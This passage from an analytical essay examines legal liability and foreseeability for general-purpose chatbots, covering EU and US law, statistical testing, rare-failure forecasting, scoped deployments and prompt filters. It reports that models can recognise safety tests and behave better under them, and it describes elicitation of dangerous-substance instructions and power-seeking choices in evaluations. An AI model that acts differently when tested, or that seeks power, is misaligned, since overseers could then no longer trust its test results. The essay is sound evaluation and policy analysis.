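She would first have to overcome the objection that the chatbot's answer is mere information, which the directive does not cover. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The chatbot company could compare its answer to that column, and the woman could reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the answer. It is uncertain which argument would succeed.

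Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias concluded nearly the opposite about machines that learn. If his self-adjusting elevator injured someone, its manufacturer could not avoid liability just by showing that the elevator had changed its own settings. The executive who missed a meeting would still get no compensation, because the directive does not cover that kind of damage.

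The rules on evidence could matter most for closed models. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. For the woman on warfarin, this might include test results, complaints about similar answers and the results of searching the training data. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

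The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use, or if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

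The maker can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, though member states can remove this defence in some cases. Showing that the woman's question was missing from the company's training data would not be enough, because a pharmacist could have discovered the problem by typing in similar questions.

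Liability can also shift to a customer who changes the product. Hacker and Holweg argue that a business that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer under the directive, just as it may become a provider under the AI Act. A clinic that retrained the chatbot on its own records might count as a manufacturer, but the woman, who only asked a question, would not.

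In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, but courts widely hold manufacturers responsible for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver took a Ford sports car past 100 miles an hour and crashed after the tread separated from a tyre that was not safe at that speed. A federal appeals court applying Louisiana law held that Ford should have given an adequate warning. Driving that fast was not the car's normal use, but the court found it foreseeable because Ford had built the car with a powerful engine and marketed its appeal to young drivers. Misuse that a manufacturer could not reasonably foresee can still defeat or reduce a claim, and OpenAI has pleaded unforeseeable use as a defence. A company that advertises a chatbot for almost any task will find that defence harder to establish.

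## Can developers foresee failures without a defined training distribution?

Even if nobody can say what population a model's training data represent, a company that hosts a chatbot can test it on a random sample of last month's prompts and count the failures. It can't do this for models that customers download and run on their own machines.

Sampling works well for common uses and common failures. Rare ones need much larger samples, or a way of forecasting them from smaller ones.

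### What people use chatbots for

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They took one message from each, removed personal details with a program, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. Nobody on the team read the messages. The table shows the five topics whose shares they tracked over a year.

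| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, such as programming and calculation | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

About 10% of all messages to ChatGPT asked for tutoring or teaching, so OpenAI could easily foresee that people would use it for education, no matter how broadly the company described the product.

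Similar models can have very different deployment distributions. Programming made up 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) classified 35% of Claude.ai conversations as computing and mathematical tasks. The companies classify conversations differently, but Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of an earlier, similar gap to differences between the two products' users.

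Such studies can miss rare or sensitive uses. Chatterji and colleagues left out business and education plans, people who said they were under 18, people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations and banned accounts. A study of dangerous uses would need to include some of this excluded data.

Anthropic's Clio program groups similar conversations into clusters and has a language model summarise each one. To protect privacy, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts (*Clio*, 2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a small cluster. A dangerous use by 30 people could therefore disappear from the results or end up inside a larger cluster with a harmless description.

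A random sample can also miss rare uses by chance. Suppose one message in ten million asks about a particular drug interaction. Consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so it would receive about 260 such questions daily. A random sample of 1.1 million messages would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose a developer tests a model on $n$ randomly chosen real prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

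$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 100,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of about 0.4%, because it doesn't account for failures being rare.

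However, if the chatbot receives a billion prompts a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 30,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower. But even if the model fails only once in a million prompts, users will see about 1,000 failures a day, and a test of 100,000 prompts will find none about 90% of the time. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would have to test three billion prompts and find no failures.

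The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If its graders miss half of them at random, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Missed failures are a serious problem for medical or legal advice, because a wrong answer can look sensible to a non-expert.

Developers can learn more about a known danger by testing it directly. A random sample of 100,000 prompts might contain hardly any questions about drug interactions. If pharmacists write 300 realistic ones and the model answers all of them safely, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for questions like these. But the developer must first think to test drug interactions, and the bound applies only if the pharmacists' questions are representative of what patients ask.

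### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A chatbot's answers vary randomly, so a prompt that it refuses today might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability:

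$$p(x) = P(\text{the answer to } x \text{ shows the behaviour})$$

Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The aim is to estimate $Q(n)$ for a large deployment from a much smaller test.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

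$$\psi = -\log(-\log p(x))$$

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the shape called Gumbel. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

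$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

By definition, one prompt in $n$ scores above the level $Q_\psi(n)$, so

$$-\log n \approx a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back to a probability:

$$Q(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −8 to −6, so it should shrink by another quarter to −4.5 for one prompt in 10,000, and to about −3.4 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer roughly once in 2,400 attempts, although no test prompt came near that rate.

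To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts requesting instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested several Claude models on sets of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the models' behaviour on large sets. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

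| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 prompts, from a test of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of that average, because 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

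In most of these tests, a harmful answer meant one particular sentence or keyword, whose probability researchers can calculate without generating whole answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

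Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary instructions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

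The experiments covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who used 100,000 tests to forecast behaviour over a billion prompts would be extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, further than Jones and colleagues checked the straight line. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution and did not examine what happens when the distributions differ. A developer has to define a behaviour before measuring its elicitation probabilities, so the method cannot forecast dangers that nobody has thought of.

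### Testing on real conversations

Prompts written for a test may differ from real ones in length, style or subject. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add that most safety tests cover too little and that models can generally recognise them as tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail more often in use than its test results suggest, and adding more tests of the same kind won't correct this underestimate.

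*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes reusing conversations with an earlier model. The researchers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation unchanged and have the new model write the next reply. According to an online summary of the paper, when the actual frequency of a type of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. This is useful to a company deciding whether a new model is safer than its predecessor, but it is easier to predict that a behaviour will become more common than to predict by how much.

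Outsiders may be able to make rougher estimates from public data. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with rates in its own products. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within about a factor of 11 of the product rate. Some types of failure were 10,000 times more common than others, so this is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones. Predictions from OpenAI's own simulated deployments were more accurate.

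These comparisons come from the company whose models they assess, and the underlying conversations are private. Replayed conversations have the same weakness as an old agent's records, since a new model might have led the conversation elsewhere. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to targeted tests and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

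### Predicting success on one question

An overall failure rate doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. That score doesn't help anyone predict the model's result on a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard.

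Human intuition is not a reliable guide either. Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve hard college-level mathematics but struggle with some basic arithmetic. Someone who has seen a model pass a difficult exam would trust it with simple sums. Models can also fail after changes that a person would hardly notice. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether a price fell within a given range. Adding typos reduced its accuracy from 96% to 80%. On another task, identifying who received something in a sentence, rewording the prompt reduced its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

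This is indirect evidence that people misjudge models, because neither group asked people to predict the results. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that noticeably reduced accuracy, so their figures don't show how often a small change matters.

Zhou and colleagues tried to replace intuition with a systematic description of what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. They then had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and a model's ability is only 2, the model will probably fail, even if its other abilities are high.

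One of the scales measures how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised the answers to common ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore one of many reasons to expect failure, and nobody has to decide whether the question lies outside the training distribution.

The researchers then trained a small statistical program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model that used the question's text and a simpler program that used only the average meaning of the question's words. The table gives each predictor's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing), averaged over 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

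| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On benchmarks that were new to the predictor, the ratings worked better for GPT-4o (0.83) than for the reasoning model o1 (0.71). These benchmarks may not have been new to the models, since nobody checked whether the questions were in their training data. Zhou and colleagues think more varied questions, including more very hard ones, would improve the results.

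Their probabilities were also fairly accurate. On average, the predicted chance of success differed from the actual rate by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A developer could use the ratings to estimate how often a model will succeed on a new kind of work, even without knowing exactly which tasks the model will fail.

The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 version of the study, so always predicting success would have been right equally often.

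Huang and colleagues used the model's internal values instead. To answer the price question correctly, a model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers found where Llama represents such intermediate results. For a new question, their method copies the relevant internal values from that question into the model while it processes another question that it is known to answer correctly. If the answer changes as it should, the model probably computed the intermediate result properly for the new question, so the method predicts a correct answer.

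They tested this method on five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the prompt. It was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes, and on average its AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign in the price questions, its AUC was 0.86, compared with at most 0.63 for methods based on the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence worked better on one task when they made the prompt longer.

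The method depends on researchers already knowing how the model solves the task. They understood the steps for comparing prices, but only partly understood those for an exam covering subjects from law to algebra. On the exam's unaltered questions, the method did no better than the model's own confidence. It would be even harder to apply to an open-ended request for medical advice, because nobody has identified the steps that lead to a good answer.

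### When use changes after release

Samples of prompts go out of date. ChatGPT's image-related messages rose sharply in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image-generation features, and an earlier sample would have been a poor guide to the kinds of image people then requested. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, so a test weighted towards November's most common tasks would have covered less of what people were doing by February.

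Some changes in use are seasonal. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's data, partly because the later sample overlapped with school and university holidays. A developer can expect coursework to rise again when term starts. Frequent sampling also helps. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) increased its sampling rate enough to follow use by the hour.

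People who adapt to the model itself are harder to anticipate. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers, for example, may adjust their prompts to the model's weaknesses. A small trial release can reveal some of this behavior, but its users may not be typical and may not have had time to discover what the model can do.

### Rates, kinds and single events

People can foresee how often a system will fail, in what ways it will fail, or that it will fail on a particular occasion, and each requires different evidence. For example, we can imagine that a developer has not yet released the chatbot that told a woman on warfarin that a mouth gel was safe.

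A chatbot's developer could estimate how often it will fail, such as one seriously wrong answer in every 5,000 about medicines, by replaying real medical conversations and having pharmacists check the answers. The estimate would include mistakes nobody had anticipated, as long as the pharmacists recognised them. It would be reliable only for failures common enough to appear in the sample, or only slightly rarer, so that the developer could extrapolate. It would become less reliable as people began to use the chatbot differently.

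Foreseeing a kind of failure means being able to describe it in advance, for example as "missing a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner". This doesn't require statistics. A pharmacist could suggest this failure from general knowledge, and the developer could then write test questions to measure how often it occurs. A kind of failure can be obvious even when its rate is unknown. Before Anthropic's hacking tests reached real companies, anyone could have described the danger of a test machine with an open internet connection, but nobody had a good estimate of how often models would use that connection to break into real systems.

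The developer could not foresee that this woman would ask about this gel and receive this wrong answer. It doesn't know who will ask or how they will word the question, and the same question may produce a safe answer on another day. Once she has typed her question, a predictor could estimate the chance of a bad answer and send risky cases to a person.

Such a predictor would produce many false alarms, because serious failures are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and it catches 80% of the dangerous answers but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 9,990 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Huang and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their test did not face this problem. A company might still accept about 125 false warnings for each dangerous answer caught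 if the harm is a serious bleed and the response to a warning is only to suggest calling a pharmacist.

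## Can a general-purpose system be given a declared scope?

A developer can estimate how often a chatbot fails on last month's prompts, but whether that rate is good enough depends on what the chatbot is meant to be used for. A declared scope is a published statement of the tasks, users and conditions for which a company offers a system. The maker of a narrow system can state its scope in one line, such as "lymph-node slides from these three hospitals, for review by a pathologist". Some researchers argue that nobody can properly test a system without a declared scope.

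### The case against systems without a scope

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of general ability to a museum in a children's book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world. It has a room for carrots, a room for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues find the same arbitrariness in two influential benchmarks. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas for this test of language understanding, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licensing and format. The eight or nine tasks they kept don't systematically cover the skills needed to understand English. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji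 and colleagues think adding more tasks or pictures would not solve the problem, because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices.

Both benchmarks are now old, but *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) applies the same objection to tests of AI agents for businesses.

The objection concerns what a benchmark score can show. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks as useful for well-scoped tasks and recommend other methods, such as audits and adversarial tests, for exploring a system's wider behaviour. Gebru and Torres (2024) go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to its abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

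Taken literally, this is too strong for today's chatbots, since developers can test them on real prompts and known dangers. But developers lack a way to decide when they have tested enough and what score counts as a pass. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%. Users may send a general-purpose chatbot pictures of both, so a single passing score may not suit all its uses.

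*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining an operational design domain for general-purpose models, as is done for self-driving cars. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. For a car, it might be motorways in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Engineers can then list the hazards that could arise in those conditions and estimate how likely and severe each one is. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, general-purpose models have so many applications that evaluating their risks is intractable.

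In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) similarly hold that every safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) should describe where the system will operate. They note that these descriptions depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary. An engineer can therefore write one without knowing the training distribution, but may leave out a condition nobody thought of.

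A written scope also gives outsiders something to check. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, argues in *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to a US government agency, that where there are no legal standards, auditors can only hold developers to claims the developers have already specified.

### Generality as the product

One objection to a declared scope is that people use chatbots because they are general. A version of ChatGPT limited to practical guidance, the largest topic that Chatterji and colleagues found, would have excluded seven in ten messages. People also change topic within a conversation. A tenant who asks for a letter about a broken boiler may next ask what landlords must do by law, and then how to restart the boiler.

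In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) agree that generality is not a problem in itself, because many particular uses, such as hiring and lending, already have rules.

This is a good argument against requiring every system to be narrow, but a weaker one against requiring companies to say what they have tested. A company could publish results for translation and programming, say that it has not tested the chatbot on drug doses, and still let people ask about anything. Such a notice would inconvenience users little, though some would ignore it. Whether it protected the company legally would depend on what else the company told customers.

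### The model, the product and the deployment

A company can also keep the model general and limit what it builds on top. Suppose a developer trains a language model, a software company builds a customer-service product on it, and an electricity supplier installs the product on its website. Each could declare a scope.

| Level | Who declares the scope | What it could say |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Supported languages and file types, and a few forbidden uses |
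| Product | Software company | Text-based customer service for businesses that keep account records |
| Deployment | Electricity supplier | Billing questions from its household customers |

Wang and colleagues argue that purpose exists at the level of applications. When a developer trains a system for one task, such as predicting which borrowers will repay, evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and can repeat one another's tests. Training a model to predict the next word gives evaluators no such target. They instead measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, which Wang and colleagues think are often only weakly related to performance on real tasks. Businesses also change a model's behaviour through prompts and further training, so tests of the original model may not apply to their products.

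For the same reason, they recommend that regulators focus on uses and consequences. The same model might produce unsuitable material when writing children's stories, and invent a precedent or expose a client's secrets when drafting legal documents. The two uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to either risk.

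Some limits still make sense for the model itself. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. For example, a developer that cannot say what its model is for could still reasonably forbid help with chemical weapons in every product.

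Even a scope written for a single product is sometimes too broad. The software company can test whether its product finds the right account and passes difficult conversations to staff, but it doesn't know every customer's prices and rules. The electricity supplier knows its own prices and rules, so it can write the most precise scope. But it may know little about language models, so it would need the developer's test results and a list of known weaknesses.

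### Modelling acceptable prompts

A deployment also needs a way to keep out prompts beyond its scope. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that learns only from acceptable prompts and flags anything sufficiently different. The filter's designers don't need to know the language model's training distribution, because they choose the acceptable prompts themselves.

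The filter starts with $m$ safe prompts, $x_1, \dots, x_m$. An embedding model converts each one into a vector $\phi(x_i)$ of length 1, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. Let $r_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest safe prompt. For a new prompt $y$, let $\rho(y)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. The filter computes

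$$\text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\,\#\{i : \|\phi(y)-\phi(x_i)\| \leq r_i\}$$

$$\text{recall}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : \|\phi(y)-\phi(x_i)\| \leq \rho(y)\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Density is high if $y$ falls within the neighbourhoods of many safe prompts. Recall is high if many safe prompts fall within the neighbourhood of $y$. Two further measures, precision and coverage, record only whether each count is above zero.

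Ganguly and colleagues use three embedding models, which together give 12 numbers per prompt. They fit a statistical model to the numbers from safe prompts and treat a new prompt as suspicious if its numbers are unusual. The statistical model is either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples.

The main training set had about 40,000 prompts from public instruction and conversation datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Far fewer may be enough, since about 1,000 safe examples brought the AUC close to 0.9.

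The error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report appear to be the share of harmful prompts that get through when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones. They describe their main figure as the reverse, the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. But on one benchmark the figure is 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, and no whole number of the 1,500 safe test prompts gives that percentage. The table uses the first interpretation, for the version with the support vector machine, so the false-alarm rate is 5% in every row.

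| Harmful material | AUC | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Human-resources policy violations (PolyGuard) | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| Harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

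The filter did very well on some benchmarks and only slightly better than guessing on others. Some of the good results may have little to do with harm, because the safe examples were mostly instructions to a chatbot, and an offensive comment differs from those in style as well as content. A fairer test would include harmless comments from the same websites as the offensive ones and check that the filter accepts them.

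The filter caught all but two of the 46 prompts that disguised harmful requests as a student's questions, though this is a small sample.

Neither this filter nor any other method Ganguly and colleagues tried did significantly better than chance on a dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The methods failed because the two groups were very similar and the chosen responses also contained a lot of profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach works only if safe and harmful texts lie in separate regions. This fits the theoretical results on out-of-distribution detection, which rule out a detector that works everywhere.

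The filter's reliance on batches could also be a problem in practice. Without recall and coverage, which use the other prompts in the batch, the share of harmful prompts that got through on four benchmarks rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. In a test with many harmful prompts, each has similar prompts nearby, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few safe examples. In a real service, a harmful prompt might be the only one of its kind that day, so its nearest neighbours would be ordinary prompts. Its neighbourhood could then extend far enough to include safe examples, which would make the prompt look normal.

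Such a filter would suit a general-purpose chatbot poorly, since a 5% false-alarm rate would block one acceptable message in 20. It suits a narrow service better. Ganguly and colleagues report that when the acceptable texts were mathematics problems, nearly all methods separated them well from texts on subjects such as philosophy or cooking.

### An assistant for billing questions

The electricity supplier's assistant is a narrow service of this kind. Its scope statement might read as follows.

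| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Users | Household customers who have logged in |
| Tasks | Explaining charges, payment dates and ways to pay |
| Information | The customer's bills for the past two years and current prices |
| Actions | Reading the account, but not changing it or issuing refunds |
| Language | English, in text only |
| Passed to staff | Disputes, disconnections, and any mention of illness or danger |

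The last row is necessary because a message can be about billing and still be dangerous to handle automatically. A customer might write, "My bill is so high that I've stopped using my oxygen machine." A filter that tests only the topic would probably accept this message, so the supplier needs a separate check for medical and safety problems.

For the main filter, the supplier could collect 5,000 past billing questions, have staff remove unsuitable ones, and set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of billing questions pass. Suppose customers send 20,000 messages a month, 18,000 of them in scope. The filter would wrongly send about 900 in-scope messages to staff. If it missed 2% of the other 2,000, about 40 out-of-scope messages would reach the model.

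Most of the messages the filter misses would probably be close to billing. A question about tampering with a meter to lower a bill is much harder to recognise than a request for a poem, because it shares many words with an honest question about a high bill. Messages that combine a billing question with a request for a history essay are also difficult, so the filter should check each sentence as well as the whole message.

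The supplier can test this assistant much as a hospital would test a tissue classifier, because it has a definite stream of messages to sample from and its accounts contain the right answers. Staff could draw 3,000 random messages that passed the filter and compare each answer with the customer's account. If they find no wrong amounts, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, or about 17 wrong amounts a month. They would also need targeted tests for rare cases, such as a final bill after a death, and a set of messages written to get past the filter. They should repeat the tests when prices change or the supplier adds a new type of contract.

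None of this narrows the underlying model. It still accepts any sequence of tokens up to its maximum length, and the same model could be writing poems for another company's customers. The supplier can tell it to answer only billing questions, but that instruction is just more input text, which makes other answers less likely but not impossible. Further training on billing conversations would not make the model narrow either, since Wang and colleagues still count a fine-tuned model as general-purpose.

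If a request for an essay gets past the filter, the model may therefore write the essay. The supplier can prevent more serious mistakes by limiting what the assistant can do. Because the assistant has no permission to issue refunds, a customer can't get one by tricking the model.

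## Does the unforeseeability excuse survive?

An electricity supplier that limits its assistant to billing questions can show which messages it meant to handle and which it tried to keep out. The developer of a chatbot offered for almost any task has no such boundary. One could conclude that the developer has no excuse for any failure, because it offered the chatbot for everything, or that it has an excuse for every failure, because nobody can predict what a system without limits will do.

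Both conclusions go too far. It is more reasonable to judge the developer's decision to release a product it knew to be unpredictable, and to allow a narrower excuse for companies that declare a scope for their product, test the product within it and keep to it.

### The argument that nothing is outside

The case against the excuse runs as follows:

1. The developer offers the chatbot for almost any task and lets people type whatever they like.
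2. Every input is therefore one that the chatbot is meant to handle.
3. A developer can foresee failures on inputs that its product is meant to handle.
4. Therefore the developer could have foreseen every failure.

Few scholars, if any, seem to defend all of this, but parts of it appear elsewhere. For example, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if its provider presents it broadly and without consistent limits.

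The argument is flawed because permitting any input does not make every failure foreseeable. A developer decides which inputs to permit, but what it can foresee depends on what it knows or could find out. For example, a post office that accepts any sealed parcel can expect some of them to leak. But if a parcel contains a chemical invented last week, the post office could not have foreseen what that chemical would do to its sorting machines, even though it agreed to carry the parcel.

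Models have oddities that nobody would guess from the terms on which a company offers them. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a law article about harm caused by AI, mentions that some large models were unusually good at counting to nine. A developer that accepts any picture has permitted pictures of nine objects, but it may not have expected the model to count them unusually well. A quick test with one to ten objects would have revealed the pattern, so whether the developer should have known about it depends on whether a reasonable developer would have run that test.

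A weaker premise would repair the argument. A developer that offers a product for some use should take reasonable care to find out how it fails in that use. A developer that offers a product for many uses then has a broad duty to test, and can't blame customers for straying from the product's purpose. But it can still argue that reasonable testing would not have revealed a particular failure.

### The argument that nothing is foreseeable

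The opposite argument begins with the same lack of limits:

1. Nobody is at fault for a harm that they could not have foreseen.
2. To foresee a system's failures, a developer must know the limits within which it behaves as expected.
3. Nobody can state such limits for a general-purpose model.
4. Therefore the developer of a general-purpose model is not at fault for its failures.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi come closest to this position, though they wrote in 2020 about neural networks in general. They describe an experiment in which glasses with colourful frames fooled a face-recognition system, which often made mistakes with high confidence. In another, researchers altered pictures of a school bus and a pyramid in ways people couldn't see, and a network labelled both as ostriches. Erdélyi and Erdélyi infer that some failures may be impossible to anticipate, so that nobody is legally liable for them.

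They propose compensating the injured people through guarantee schemes, which would pay claims that are extremely hard or impossible to win in court. The schemes would be modelled on those that protect customers of financial firms, and the AI industry would fund at least part of them.

The examples don't support the wide excuse, because they show only that nobody could foresee a particular event, not that nobody could foresee that kind of event. Nobody would have guessed that the network would classify the bus as an ostrich, but the maker of a self-driving car only needs to know that small changes to an image can make a network misclassify a bus, which the experiment had shown. Erdélyi and Erdélyi themselves say that foreseeing the type of harm is enough for strict liability.

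The same reply applies to the chatbot that told a woman on warfarin that a mouth gel was safe, because a pharmacist could have predicted that a chatbot might miss a dangerous drug interaction.

The wide argument is more convincing when the kind of harm is new. Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite legal scholars who think interactions among a system's parts could produce kinds of harm nobody foresaw. This could happen, and a developer that had tested carefully would have a good excuse. But a narrow system could also cause a new kind of harm, so the excuse wouldn't follow from the lack of a defined training distribution. The excuse would also be temporary, because other developers would know about that kind of harm once the first case became public.

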